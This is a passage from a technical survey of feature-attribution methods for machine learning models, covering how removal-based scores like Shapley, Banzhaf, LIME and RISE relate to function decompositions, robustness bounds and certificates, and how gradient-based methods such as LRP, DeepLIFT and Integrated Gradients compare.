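The two frameworks disagree about LIME. Covert and colleagues accept its image version but object to its tabular version. Gevaert and Saeys accept the tabular version, which they treat as baseline removal, but find that the image version may not qualify because the number of segments varies from image to image.

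Their main step is to show that a removal rule amounts to a way of splitting the function into parts. There is one part for each subset $S$, and it depends only on the features in $S$. To get the part for $S$, remove all the other features and subtract what the smaller parts already account for:

$$g_S = P_{\bar S}(f) - \sum_{T\subsetneq S} g_T$$

The parts for single features are main effects, and the parts for larger subsets are interaction effects. All the parts sum to $f$. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every way of writing $f$ as such a sum comes from some set of removal operators, so choosing how to remove features is equivalent to choosing how to split the function.

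For the small model at $(2,1)$, with the two-row data, the parts are:

| Removal rule | Constant | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Marginal | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Product of marginals | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional | 7 | 7 | 7 | −7 |

Each row sums to 14. A summary rule then decides how much of each part a feature gets. The Shapley value divides every part equally among its members, so $x_1$ gets $3 + 4/2 = 5$ under marginal removal. Removing one feature at a time gives each member the whole part. Adding one feature to nothing counts only the main effects. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a part with $k$ features a share of $1/2^{k-1}$. (A related family of proofs splits the function into Taylor terms instead.)

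The oldest decomposition of this type is the functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, which Gevaert and Saeys trace to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. Its removal rule averages over the missing features as if all features were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For the small model this gives

$$f = \tfrac{11}{6} + \left(3x_1 + x_1^2 - \tfrac{11}{6}\right) + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) + 2\left(x_1^2-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

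The terms after the constant are the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and their interaction. Each averages to zero over any feature it contains. If the features are independent and uniform, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the model's variance: $1.339 + 0.037 + 0.030 = 1.406$. The main effect of $x_1$ accounts for about 95% of it.

A rule from game theory divides the interaction by splitting its variance equally between the two features, which gives totals of 1.354 for $x_1$ and 0.052 for $x_2$. These totals are the Shapley effects, which are used to explain a model over a whole dataset. Gevaert and Saeys credit Owen with connecting them to the ANOVA parts in 2014. Other researchers later linked more Shapley-based methods to decompositions, and Gevaert and Saeys extend the link to removal-based scores in general.

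Splitting a prediction into main effects and interactions explains some odd results of removal-based methods. Under conditional removal, two features that carry the same information have large main effects and a negative interaction, because the second feature adds nothing to the first. If each main effect is $7$ and the interaction is $-7$, removing one feature at a time gives both $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of $7 - 7 = 0$, although together they determine the prediction. The Shapley value gives each $7 - 3.5 = 3.5$. The model $7x_1$ has the same main effects and interaction under conditional removal, although it does not use $x_2$. The negative interaction therefore comes from the overlap between the features in the data.

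Gevaert and Saeys therefore restate the game-theoretic axioms as conditions on the model, which they call functional axioms. Functional null requires a score of zero for any feature the model does not use. Consider $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\sigma$. At the input $(0,1)$, their formula for the conditional Shapley value gives the unused feature $x_2$ a score of $\sigma/2$. Since the scores must sum to zero at this input, $x_1$ gets $-\sigma/2$.

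The functional dummy condition applies to a feature whose effect the model adds to the rest. The feature's score must depend only on that feature, and the feature must have no interactions. Conditional removal violates this condition for the sum $x_1 + x_2$ on the two-row data. The average output is 1.5, and at $(2,1)$ either feature alone is enough to determine the full output of 3. Each feature therefore scores 0.75, and the method assigns them an interaction of $-1.5$ even though the model only adds them. Marginal removal scores them 1 and 0.5, the distance of each feature from its own average, and assigns no interaction.

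Baseline removal can violate functional symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that play the same role in the model and have the same value. For $x_1 + x_2$ at $(3,3)$ with the baseline $(0,1)$, the scores are 3 and 2 because the features start from different baselines. Gevaert and Saeys use the functional axioms to describe what a method guarantees, and they do not require a good method to satisfy all of them. For instance, a user who wants to see indirect influence has to give up functional null.

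### Why Integrated Gradients falls outside

Integrated Gradients depends on derivatives along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and no weighted sum of the kind Gevaert and Saeys define can reproduce it when the explained behaviour is the prediction. With two features, such a sum would score $x_1$ as $\alpha f(x_1,x_2)$ plus terms that each lack at least one of the features. Only $\alpha f$ can contain an interaction between the two features, so $x_1$ must receive the same fraction $\alpha$ of the interaction in every model. The Shapley value does this with $\alpha = 1/2$. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ half of $x_1x_2$ but two thirds of $2x_1^2x_2$, so no single $\alpha$ fits both.

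The methods are still closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Integrated Gradients is the limit of the Shapley value when features are added gradually. Suppose the change in each feature from baseline to input is divided into $m$ small steps, each step is treated as a separate player, and a feature's score is the sum of the Shapley values of its steps. As $m$ grows, the paths produced by random orderings of the steps concentrate around the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for a smooth model the scores approach those of Integrated Gradients. Removing whole features evaluates the model only at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input, so the model's behaviour inside the box doesn't affect the scores.

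## How robust removal-based methods are

Both the removal rule and the summary rule can make a method's scores jump when the input barely changes. Researchers first studied this one method at a time. For example, *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) has separate theorems for SHAP, for RISE and for methods that remove single features. Lin and colleagues instead bound the effect of each rule separately and multiply the two bounds, so one theorem covers every combination they study.

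The proof makes two assumptions about the model. One is that the model is Lipschitz, meaning that some number $L$ satisfies

$$|f(x)-f(\tilde x)| \le L\,\|x-\tilde x\|$$

for every pair of inputs, where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The other is that outputs stay between $-B$ and $B$. A classifier that returns probabilities has $B = 1$.

### How removal changes the Lipschitz constant

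When the values of a fixed set $S$ of kept features change from $x_S$ to $\tilde x_S$, baseline and marginal removal can use the same fill-in values for both inputs, because the distribution $q$ of the missing values doesn't depend on the kept ones. The completed inputs then differ only in the kept features, so the model's outputs differ by at most $L\,\|x_S-\tilde x_S\|$. This bound still holds after averaging over the fill-in values, so $v(S)$ has the same Lipschitz constant $L$ as the model.

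Under conditional removal, changing the input also changes the distribution of the fill-ins. Lin and colleagues therefore split the change in $v(S)$ into two parts. Changing the kept features while holding the distribution of fill-ins fixed contributes at most $L\,\|x_S-\tilde x_S\|$, as before. Changing the distribution while holding the kept features fixed contributes at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the two conditional distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Lin and colleagues assume that this distance is at most $M\,\|x_S-\tilde x_S\|$, so the constant for $v(S)$ becomes $L + 2BM$.

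So $M$ measures how fast the plausible values of the missing features change as the kept features change. It is zero for independent features. For normally distributed data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the assumption holds with

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For two features with variance 1, this gives 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.54 at 0.9 and 4.99 at 0.99.

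For some data, no finite $M$ exists. Suppose a model returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. In the data, $x_1$ is below 1 half of the time, and $x_2$ is either 0 or 1. The probability that $x_2$ equals 1 is 0.1 when $x_1$ is below 1 and 0.9 otherwise. Under conditional removal, $v(\{1\})$ jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as $x_1$ passes 1. Moving the input from $(0.99, 1)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ therefore changes the Shapley values from $(-0.2, 0.7)$ to $(0.2, 0.3)$, although the model's output stays at 1. Marginal removal gives $(0, 0.5)$ at both points.

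### The summary rule as a matrix

Write the $2^d$ values $v(S)$ as one long vector $v$. The scores are then $\phi = Av$, where the matrix $A$ has a row for each feature and a column for each subset. For the Shapley value with two features, and the subsets in the order $\varnothing, \{1\}, \{2\}, \{1,2\}$,

$$A = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 1 & -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to the values $(0, 6, 0, 14)$ of the small model $3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, this matrix gives the familiar $(10, 4)$.

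If no entry of $v$ changes by more than $c$, each score changes by at most $c$ times the sum of the absolute values in its row of the matrix above. That sum is 2 for every row, so each score changes by at most $2c$. With $d$ features, the vector of scores therefore moves by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,c$ in Euclidean distance.

The same 2 appears in the factor for every summary rule that satisfies boundedness, the condition that a feature's score lies between its smallest and largest contributions to any subset. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and occlusion all satisfy it. A theorem from game theory implies that such a score is a weighted average of the contributions $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$, so the positive entries in a row sum to 1 and the negative entries to $-1$. RISE averages outputs without subtracting anything, so its rows sum to 1 and its factor is $\sqrt d$.

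### The bound for changed inputs

Multiplying the two constants gives the theorem:

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,\tilde x)\| \le C\,\|x-\tilde x\|$$

| Removal rule | $C$ for Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion | $C$ for RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal | $2\sqrt d\,L$ | $\sqrt d\,L$ |
| Conditional | $2\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)$ | $\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)$ |

The 2022 theorem for SHAP has the same constant, $2\sqrt d\,L$, for Euclidean distance. It assumes less about the model, which only has to be Lipschitz with some probability for pairs of nearby inputs, but its guarantee for the scores is also only probabilistic.

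For the small model, the theorem's bounds are about two to five times the actual changes in the scores. The model has no global Lipschitz constant, since $x_1^2x_2$ gets steeper without limit. But with a baseline of zero, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 involves only points with $x_1$ between 0 and 2.1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and $L = 14.4$ is a valid Lipschitz constant on that region. The theorem then limits the change in the scores to 41 times the change in the input for the Shapley value and occlusion, and 20 times for RISE. The actual ratios are 8.2 for the Shapley value, 13.9 for occlusion and 9.0 for RISE. The constants cannot be used to rank methods on a particular model, since RISE has half the constant of the Shapley value but its scores change more.

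The theorem's bound is even looser for linear models. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ under baseline removal is $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, so the vector of scores changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. The theorem's constant is therefore at least $2\sqrt d$ times as large as necessary.

That factor is large for images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so $2\sqrt d = 448$. Practitioners usually score patches instead, and Lin and colleagues prove that the theorem then holds with the number of patches in place of $d$. With 196 patches, the factor is 28.

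The theorem also assumes that the averages in $v(S)$ are exact. In practice, software estimates marginal and conditional averages from $m$ samples. A standard inequality guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ in one $v(S)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$m \ge \frac{2B^2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that means about 2,950 samples per subset. Sampling error adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink as the two inputs approach each other. Baseline removal needs no sampling, so it avoids this term.

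### When the model changes

Now keep the input fixed and replace the model $f$ with $\tilde f$. Each $v(S)$ is an average of outputs, so if the two models never differ by more than $c$ on the completed inputs, neither do their values $v(S)$. The matrix step is the same as before, which gives

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(\tilde f,x)\| \le h\,\max_z|f(z)-\tilde f(z)|$$

with $h = 2\sqrt d$ for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and occlusion, and $h = \sqrt d$ for RISE. The removal rule determines which inputs $z$ count. Under conditional removal the maximum covers only inputs that can occur in the data. Under baseline and marginal removal it covers all inputs, because these rules can combine values that never occur together.

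This theorem can bound how much compressing a model changes its Shapley values. If the outputs of a model with 11 features and its compressed copy never differ by more than 0.01, the Euclidean distance between their Shapley values is at most $2\sqrt{11}\times 0.01 \approx 0.066$.

Conditional removal is thus less robust to changes in the input, because it chooses fill-ins to suit the kept features, so a change in the input also changes the fill-ins. It is more robust to changes in the model, because choosing fill-ins this way means the model is run only on realistic inputs, and its behaviour elsewhere has no effect. This is why the small model and $7x_1$, which agree on the two-row data, got the same scores under conditional removal and different ones under marginal removal.

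All removal-based methods have what Lin and colleagues call weak implementation invariance. Conditional removal also has strong implementation invariance, which guarantees the same scores for any two models that agree on realistic inputs. This matters for security because people can alter models to mislead removal-based methods.

### Which summary rule is the most robust

The factor $2\sqrt d$ is the same for the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and occlusion, so it can't separate them. Lin and colleagues therefore also compute the spectral norm $\|A\|_2$, the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector:

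$$\|Av-A\tilde v\| \le \|A\|_2\,\|v-\tilde v\|$$

Here the distance between $v$ and $\tilde v$ combines the changes in all $2^d$ values, where the earlier argument used only the largest change.

| Summary rule | Spectral norm | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 3.32 |
| One fixed order | $\sqrt{2+2\cos\frac{\pi}{d+1}}$ | 1.98 |
| Shapley value | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 0.45 |
| RISE | $\sqrt{(d+1)/2^d}$ | 0.10 |
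| Banzhaf value | $1/2^{d/2-1}$ | 0.06 |

Occlusion is not very robust because every score uses the full prediction $v(N)$, so an error in $v(N)$ shifts all $d$ scores at once. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so errors in the predictions for different subsets can cancel.

Among summary rules that satisfy boundedness and symmetry, the Banzhaf value has the smallest spectral norm and occlusion the largest. To find the maximum, Lin and colleagues write each such rule as a mixture of $d$ basic rules, each of which uses contributions to subsets of a single size. A mixture's norm is never larger than the largest norm among the rules it combines, so they only need to check the basic rules. For the minimum, they cite an earlier proof by Wang and Jia, who studied the value of training data.

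The Banzhaf value isn't complete, however. Among rules that satisfy boundedness and completeness, the Shapley value has the smallest norm. Every such rule assigns a probability to each order of adding the features and averages a feature's contributions over those orders. Relabelling the features leaves the norm unchanged, and averaging the rule over all relabellings cannot raise it. That average gives every order the same probability, which is the Shapley value. The largest norm belongs to the rule that uses one fixed order, which Sundararajan and Najmi used as a counterexample. Completeness therefore keeps the norm below 2 for any number of features, but it also rules out norms as small as Banzhaf's.

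How much this matters in practice depends on the data. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares the Shapley value, a variant of it and the Banzhaf value as ways to score training examples instead of features. The Banzhaf value was the most robust to a change in the performance measure, by a large margin on the Titanic dataset, but the three were about equal on another dataset. A later section also uses the spectral norm to derive a sharper input bound for the Banzhaf value in feature attribution.

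### LIME fits only partly

Without its penalty, LIME also has the form $\phi = Av$, but $A$ depends on how it weights the masks. With the weights used on the small model earlier, where each missing feature multiplies a mask's weight by $w$, every score is a weighted average of contributions and the factor is again $2\sqrt d$. LIME's popular software uses a different formula,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{|S|/d}\right)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

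for which Lin and colleagues could not derive the norms. They computed $A$ numerically for 10 to 25 features instead. At the default settings for images, text and tables, it nearly equals the matrix of the Banzhaf value, and for very small $\sigma$ it approaches that of occlusion. This is good evidence that LIME behaves like the other methods, but it isn't a proof. A penalty that forces some coefficients to exactly zero would also make the scores a nonlinear function of $v$, which puts that version of LIME outside the theorem.

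### Experiments from 2023

Lin and colleagues first tested the input bound on synthetic data, where they could calculate $L$ and $M$. They drew four normally distributed features, with correlation $\rho$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$, generated labels using the coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$, and trained a logistic regression on 500 samples. They then shifted 50 test inputs in random directions by distances of up to 2. The changes in the scores stayed below the bound under all three removal rules. When they multiplied the trained coefficients by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest changes grew in proportion, as the theorem predicts. Conditional removal produced the largest changes, and these grew with $\rho$.

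The bound was much larger than the observed changes. A model with exactly the coefficients above has $L = 1.48$, so at a distance of 2 the theorem bounds the change in the Shapley values under baseline removal at 11.8. But four Shapley values computed from probabilities can never change by more than 4 in total.

For conditional removal at $\rho = 1$, the bound was infinite while the observed changes stayed modest. Lin and colleagues blame a loose inequality in their formula for $M$, but the cause seems to be the use of total variation distance. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then knowing $x_1$ fixes $x_2$ at a single point, and two different points have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are, so $M$ is infinite. A distance that accounted for how far the fill-ins move would give a finite bound, since a Lipschitz model's output barely changes when its input moves slightly.

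To test the theorem about model changes, they compared this logistic regression with one whose first two coefficients were swapped to give $(0, 5, 3, 1)$. At $\rho = 1$, the two models agree on all realistic inputs. Conditional removal gave them almost identical Shapley values, while baseline and marginal removal could give very different ones. As $\rho$ fell and the models began to disagree on real data, conditional removal's advantage shrank.

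The next experiments were meant to find a practical way to make scores more robust. If scores are stable when $L$ is small, training a smoother model should help. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, is one way to do this because the sizes of the weights in each layer limit $L$.

| Data | Network | Features | Weight decay | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality (4,898 wines) | fully connected | 11 measurements | 0 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 2 |
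| MNIST (handwritten digits) | small convolutional | 4×4 patches | 0 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 | 4×4 patches | 0.0075 to 0.075 | 0.1 to 2 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | ResNet-50 | 16×16 patches | 0.005 to 0.05 | 50 to 400 |

On all four datasets, scores moved less in networks trained with more weight decay. For the wine data, the researchers computed the scores exactly from all 2,048 subsets, and the effect appeared under all three removal rules. On the wine and digit data, the correlation between the scores before and after the change also improved, which would not happen if weight decay only shrank all the scores uniformly. Weight decay barely reduced accuracy on three of the datasets, but strong weight decay made the Imagenette network less accurate.

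The last experiment replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A method that explains the trained model should give very different scores once all the weights are random. On the wine data, the correlation between old and new scores fell to nearly zero for the removal-based methods but stayed around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, even with every layer randomised. The image datasets showed similar trends.

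The randomisation test result is better read as separate evidence that removal-based scores depend on what the model has learned. Lin and colleagues present it as an implication of their theorem, but the theorem only limits how much scores can change, so constant scores would satisfy the bound and still fail the test.

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) derives similar bounds for curves that show how a model's output varies with one feature over a whole dataset. Curves based on marginal removal were on average more robust to changes in the data than curves based on conditional removal, which matches the result for scores. A third type of curve, accumulated local effects, failed the randomisation test.

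### Tighter bounds and certificates

Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because $L$, $M$ and $B$ describe the model and the data everywhere, while a user cares about one input and those near it. They suggest that bounds for a particular region and size of change could be tighter.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a limit on such improvements. It considers a general bound that multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the model by that of the explanation method. For some models and methods, the scores change by exactly as much as this bound allows, so any tighter bound must use more information about the model or the method. The proof doesn't show that $2\sqrt d\,L$ is the best constant for the Shapley value, because it can use any convenient explanation method.

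Recent work mostly certifies single explanations instead. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image 100 times and record which pixels rank in the top $K$ per cent each time. If a pixel falls on the same side of the cut-off in more than a fraction $\tau$ of all possible noisy copies, its status provably stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

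$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. Since 100 copies are only a sample, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. It needs no Lipschitz constant and works for any attribution method, but it applies to the smoothed ranking and not to the original scores.

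Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on ImageNet classifiers. With scores computed at the input pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels. Occlusion did well only with scores computed at the network's final layer. They credit RISE's random masks for the difference. RISE also does far better than occlusion on spectral norm, whereas their constants in the input theorem differ only by a factor of two. However, certified pixels may not be the relevant ones. Gradients at the final layer had very high certification rates but located the relevant object no better than chance.

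When an attacker changes a few features to flip a prediction, a theorem in *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives a minimum number of the changed features that must appear among the top-ranked features. The theorem covers classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the features. Changing a feature can affect only the votes from subsets that contain it, so a successful attack tends to raise the scores of the changed features.

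Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different property, which they call stability. They keep only the top-scoring features and test whether the model's prediction stays the same when they add back a few more. In one of their examples, LIME picks out patches of a photograph that a classifier labels a loggerhead turtle, and adding three more patches changes the label to coral reef. An earlier certificate relied on a Lipschitz constant, obtained by averaging the classifier's predictions over randomly masked inputs. If the masks keep a quarter of the features, that certificate covers at most two added patches, and the averaging makes the classifier much less accurate.

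Jin and colleagues add random sets of features, up to a chosen number, and count how often the prediction stays the same. If it stays the same for all 22 of 22 random additions, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of all such additions would change it. This is weaker than a guarantee for every addition, but it applies to the original classifier and to much larger additions. On image models, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient-based methods. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart.

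Another line of work removes the error in computing the scores. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits for the exact Shapley values of a neural network under baseline or marginal removal. Its algorithm divides the subsets into groups, bounds a feature's contribution within each group using neural network verification tools, and splits groups until the limits are close enough. In the small model, the contribution of $x_1$ lies between 6 and 14. Splitting the subsets by whether they include $x_2$ shows that $x_1$ contributes exactly 14 with $x_2$ and exactly 6 without it. The two groups have equal weight, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 10.

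The method works well when the model is nearly linear within large groups, because the algorithm can then handle each group in one step. For one digit image divided into 64 patches, with more than $10^{19}$ subsets, it found the exact values in 34 seconds. On tabular data it found exact values for up to $2^{25}$ subsets, while the standard exact algorithm ran out of memory beyond $2^{20}$. It failed to find tight limits on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. These limits hold for one input at a time. Running the algorithm on two inputs shows how far apart their scores are but gives no guarantee for the inputs between them.

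## Methods built from gradients

Gradient-based methods pass a signal backwards through a neural network, from the output to the input, much as training algorithms do when they compute gradients. Removal-based methods only run a model on altered inputs. A single backward pass scores every feature at once, which saves a lot of time on an image with thousands of pixels. Several gradient-based methods compute a gradient with one part replaced, though they looked unrelated when they first appeared.

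### A gradient with a replaceable part

Each unit of a neural network adds its weighted inputs and a constant, called the bias, to get $z$, then outputs $a(z)$, where $a$ is an activation function such as the ReLU. By the chain rule, the derivative of the model's output with respect to $x_i$ is a sum over all paths through the network from $x_i$ to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives $a'(z)$ at its units.

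Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, kept this sum but allowed any function $g(z)$ in place of $a'(z)$:

$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\left(\prod_{p} w\right)\left(\prod_{p} g(z)\right)$$

Four methods then take the same form:

| Method | $g(z)$ | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
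| Gradient × input | $a'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP-ε | $a(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $\dfrac{a(z)-a(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$ | $x_i-b_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $a'(z)$, averaged over the line from $b$ to $x$ | $x_i-b_i$ |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output as the total relevance. Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to $z$. The small number ε prevents division by zero and is left out of the proofs. DeepLIFT uses differences from the baseline $b$, and $\bar z$ is the value of $z$ when the network runs on $b$. Sundararajan and colleagues describe both methods as attempts to compute "discrete gradients", which use one large step to get past flat regions.

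The proof for LRP-ε is short. Suppose a unit's relevance is its output $a(z)$ times some number $m$. An input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ contributed $w_ix_i$ to $z$, so it receives

$$\frac{w_ix_i}{z}\,a(z)\,m = x_i\cdot w_i\,\frac{a(z)}{z}\,m$$

This is $x_i$ times one more step of the chain rule, with $a(z)/z$ in place of $a'(z)$. Because $m = 1$ at the output, the same form holds at every layer down to the input. Programmers can therefore implement LRP-ε and DeepLIFT by overriding one derivative in standard software.

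### The four methods on a small ReLU network

Take the network

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

at $(2,1)$ with a baseline of zero. The two units have $z = 2$ and $z = 1$, so the output is $6 - 1 = 5$.

Under LRP-ε, the first unit gets relevance 6 and the second gets $-1$. The first unit's sum is $2 + 1 - 1$, so it passes 6 to $x_1$, 3 to $x_2$ and $-3$ to its bias. The second unit's sum is $2 - 1$, so it passes $-2$ to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Adding the relevance each input receives gives the scores $(4, 4)$.

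The gradient is $(3-1,\ 3+1) = (2, 4)$, and multiplying it by the input also gives $(4, 4)$. The two methods agree because $a(z)/z$ for a ReLU equals its derivative, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP-ε therefore equals gradient × input on any network whose only activation functions are ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence for networks without biases, but the proof also works with biases as long as they receive their share of the relevance. Here the biases receive $-3$, so the scores add up to 8 instead of 5.

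The first unit has $\bar z = -1$ and outputs 0 at the baseline. Its output rises by 2 while $z$ rises by 3, so DeepLIFT gives it a slope of $2/3$. The second unit has a slope of 1. The modified gradient is $(2-1,\ 2+1) = (1, 3)$ and the scores are $(2, 3)$, which sum to 5. Integrated Gradients also gives $(2, 3)$, because the first unit is active on the last two thirds of the line. The two methods always agree for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because $z$ changes at a constant rate along the line and the average derivative therefore equals DeepLIFT's slope.

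The two methods give different scores once a second layer is added, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of the layers, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line and then takes the average. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(f-2)$, whose output is 3, DeepLIFT multiplies the earlier scores by the new unit's average slope of $3/5$ and gets $(1.2, 1.8)$. The new unit is active only on the last $3/8$ of the line, where the gradient is $(2, 4)$, so Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, 1.5)$.

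If we remove the bias from the original network, all four methods give $(4, 4)$. No unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input, so the gradient is constant there.

### Where the equivalences fail

The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ equals one half at $z = 0$. At $z = 0.01$ its derivative is 0.25, but $a(z)/z$ is about 50, and at $z = -0.01$ it is about $-50$. A few units with inputs near zero can therefore dominate the explanation. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε gave no meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid units or softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU. The tanh function is zero at $z = 0$, so $a(z)/z$ is its average slope between 0 and $z$. On tanh networks without biases, LRP-ε matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, though it generally differs from gradient × input.

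Multiplication between units causes a different failure. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ outputs 4 at $(3,2)$. DeepLIFT in its modified-gradient form gives $(4, 4)$, which adds up to twice the output, while Integrated Gradients gives $(8/3, 4/3)$, which adds up to the output. LSTMs, an older type of network for text, contain many such products.

Transformers multiply attention weights by the signals they select, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes two sets of special LRP rules for them. AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats those weights as constants. The modified-gradient form still partly applies to transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as the input times a gradient with altered local derivatives, which matches LRP-ε up to a rescaling of each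 layer.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues also proposed a faithfulness condition. A method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ set to zero})$$

An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-$n$ if the scores of any $n$ features sum to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. Occlusion with a zero baseline satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition. When $n$ equals the number of features $d$, sensitivity-$n$ is completeness with a zero baseline. No set of scores can satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 for the model $3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, because sensitivity-1 requires the scores $(14, 8)$, which sum to 22, while sensitivity-2 requires a total of 14.

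Their theorem states that the four gradient-based methods and occlusion satisfy the condition for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear. The "only if" half is slightly too strong. The model $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ isn't linear, yet all five methods give it the scores $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, which satisfy the condition for every $n$. Sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ rules out interaction effects, not nonlinearity in general, because one number per feature cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together.

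Because features interact in real networks, Ancona and colleagues tested in 2017 how closely each method's scores match the actual change in output when features are removed. They drew 100 random sets of input features of each size and correlated each set's summed scores with the change in output from removing it. Occlusion did best for small sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets and nearly always agreed with each other, except on an LSTM. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods performed almost identically because the network was close to linear. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the change wrong.

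The choice between occlusion and Integrated Gradients depends on how many features the user is interested in. For one image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, after which Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. These tests hide pixels by setting them to zero, so, like other deletion tests, they favour methods that hide features the same way.

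### Propagation rules that lose the later layers

The modified-gradient formula does not cover a popular group of LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The αβ rule multiplies a unit's positive shares by $\alpha$ and its negative shares by $\beta$, usually with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. It becomes the $z^+$ rule, which ignores negative contributions, when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The resulting maps look clean and tend to outline objects.

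Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that these maps barely depend on the network's later layers, which decide between classes. They tested 200 images on each of three networks. The failing methods produced almost identical maps for a random class and the correct one, with a similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8.

The cause is matrix multiplication. The $z^+$ rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has the matrix

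$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and compare two classes, one with all its relevance on the first unit and the other with all of it on the second. After one layer the relevances are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three layers they are $(0.583, 0.417)$ and $(0.556, 0.444)$. The gap shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so a deep network produces nearly the same map for both classes.

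The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication by such a matrix narrows it. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which sends every vector in the same direction. The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Because real networks have finitely many layers, the researchers also measured the convergence using pairs of random relevance vectors. Nearly all the rules aligned the vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

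| Rule | Loses later layers? | Reason |
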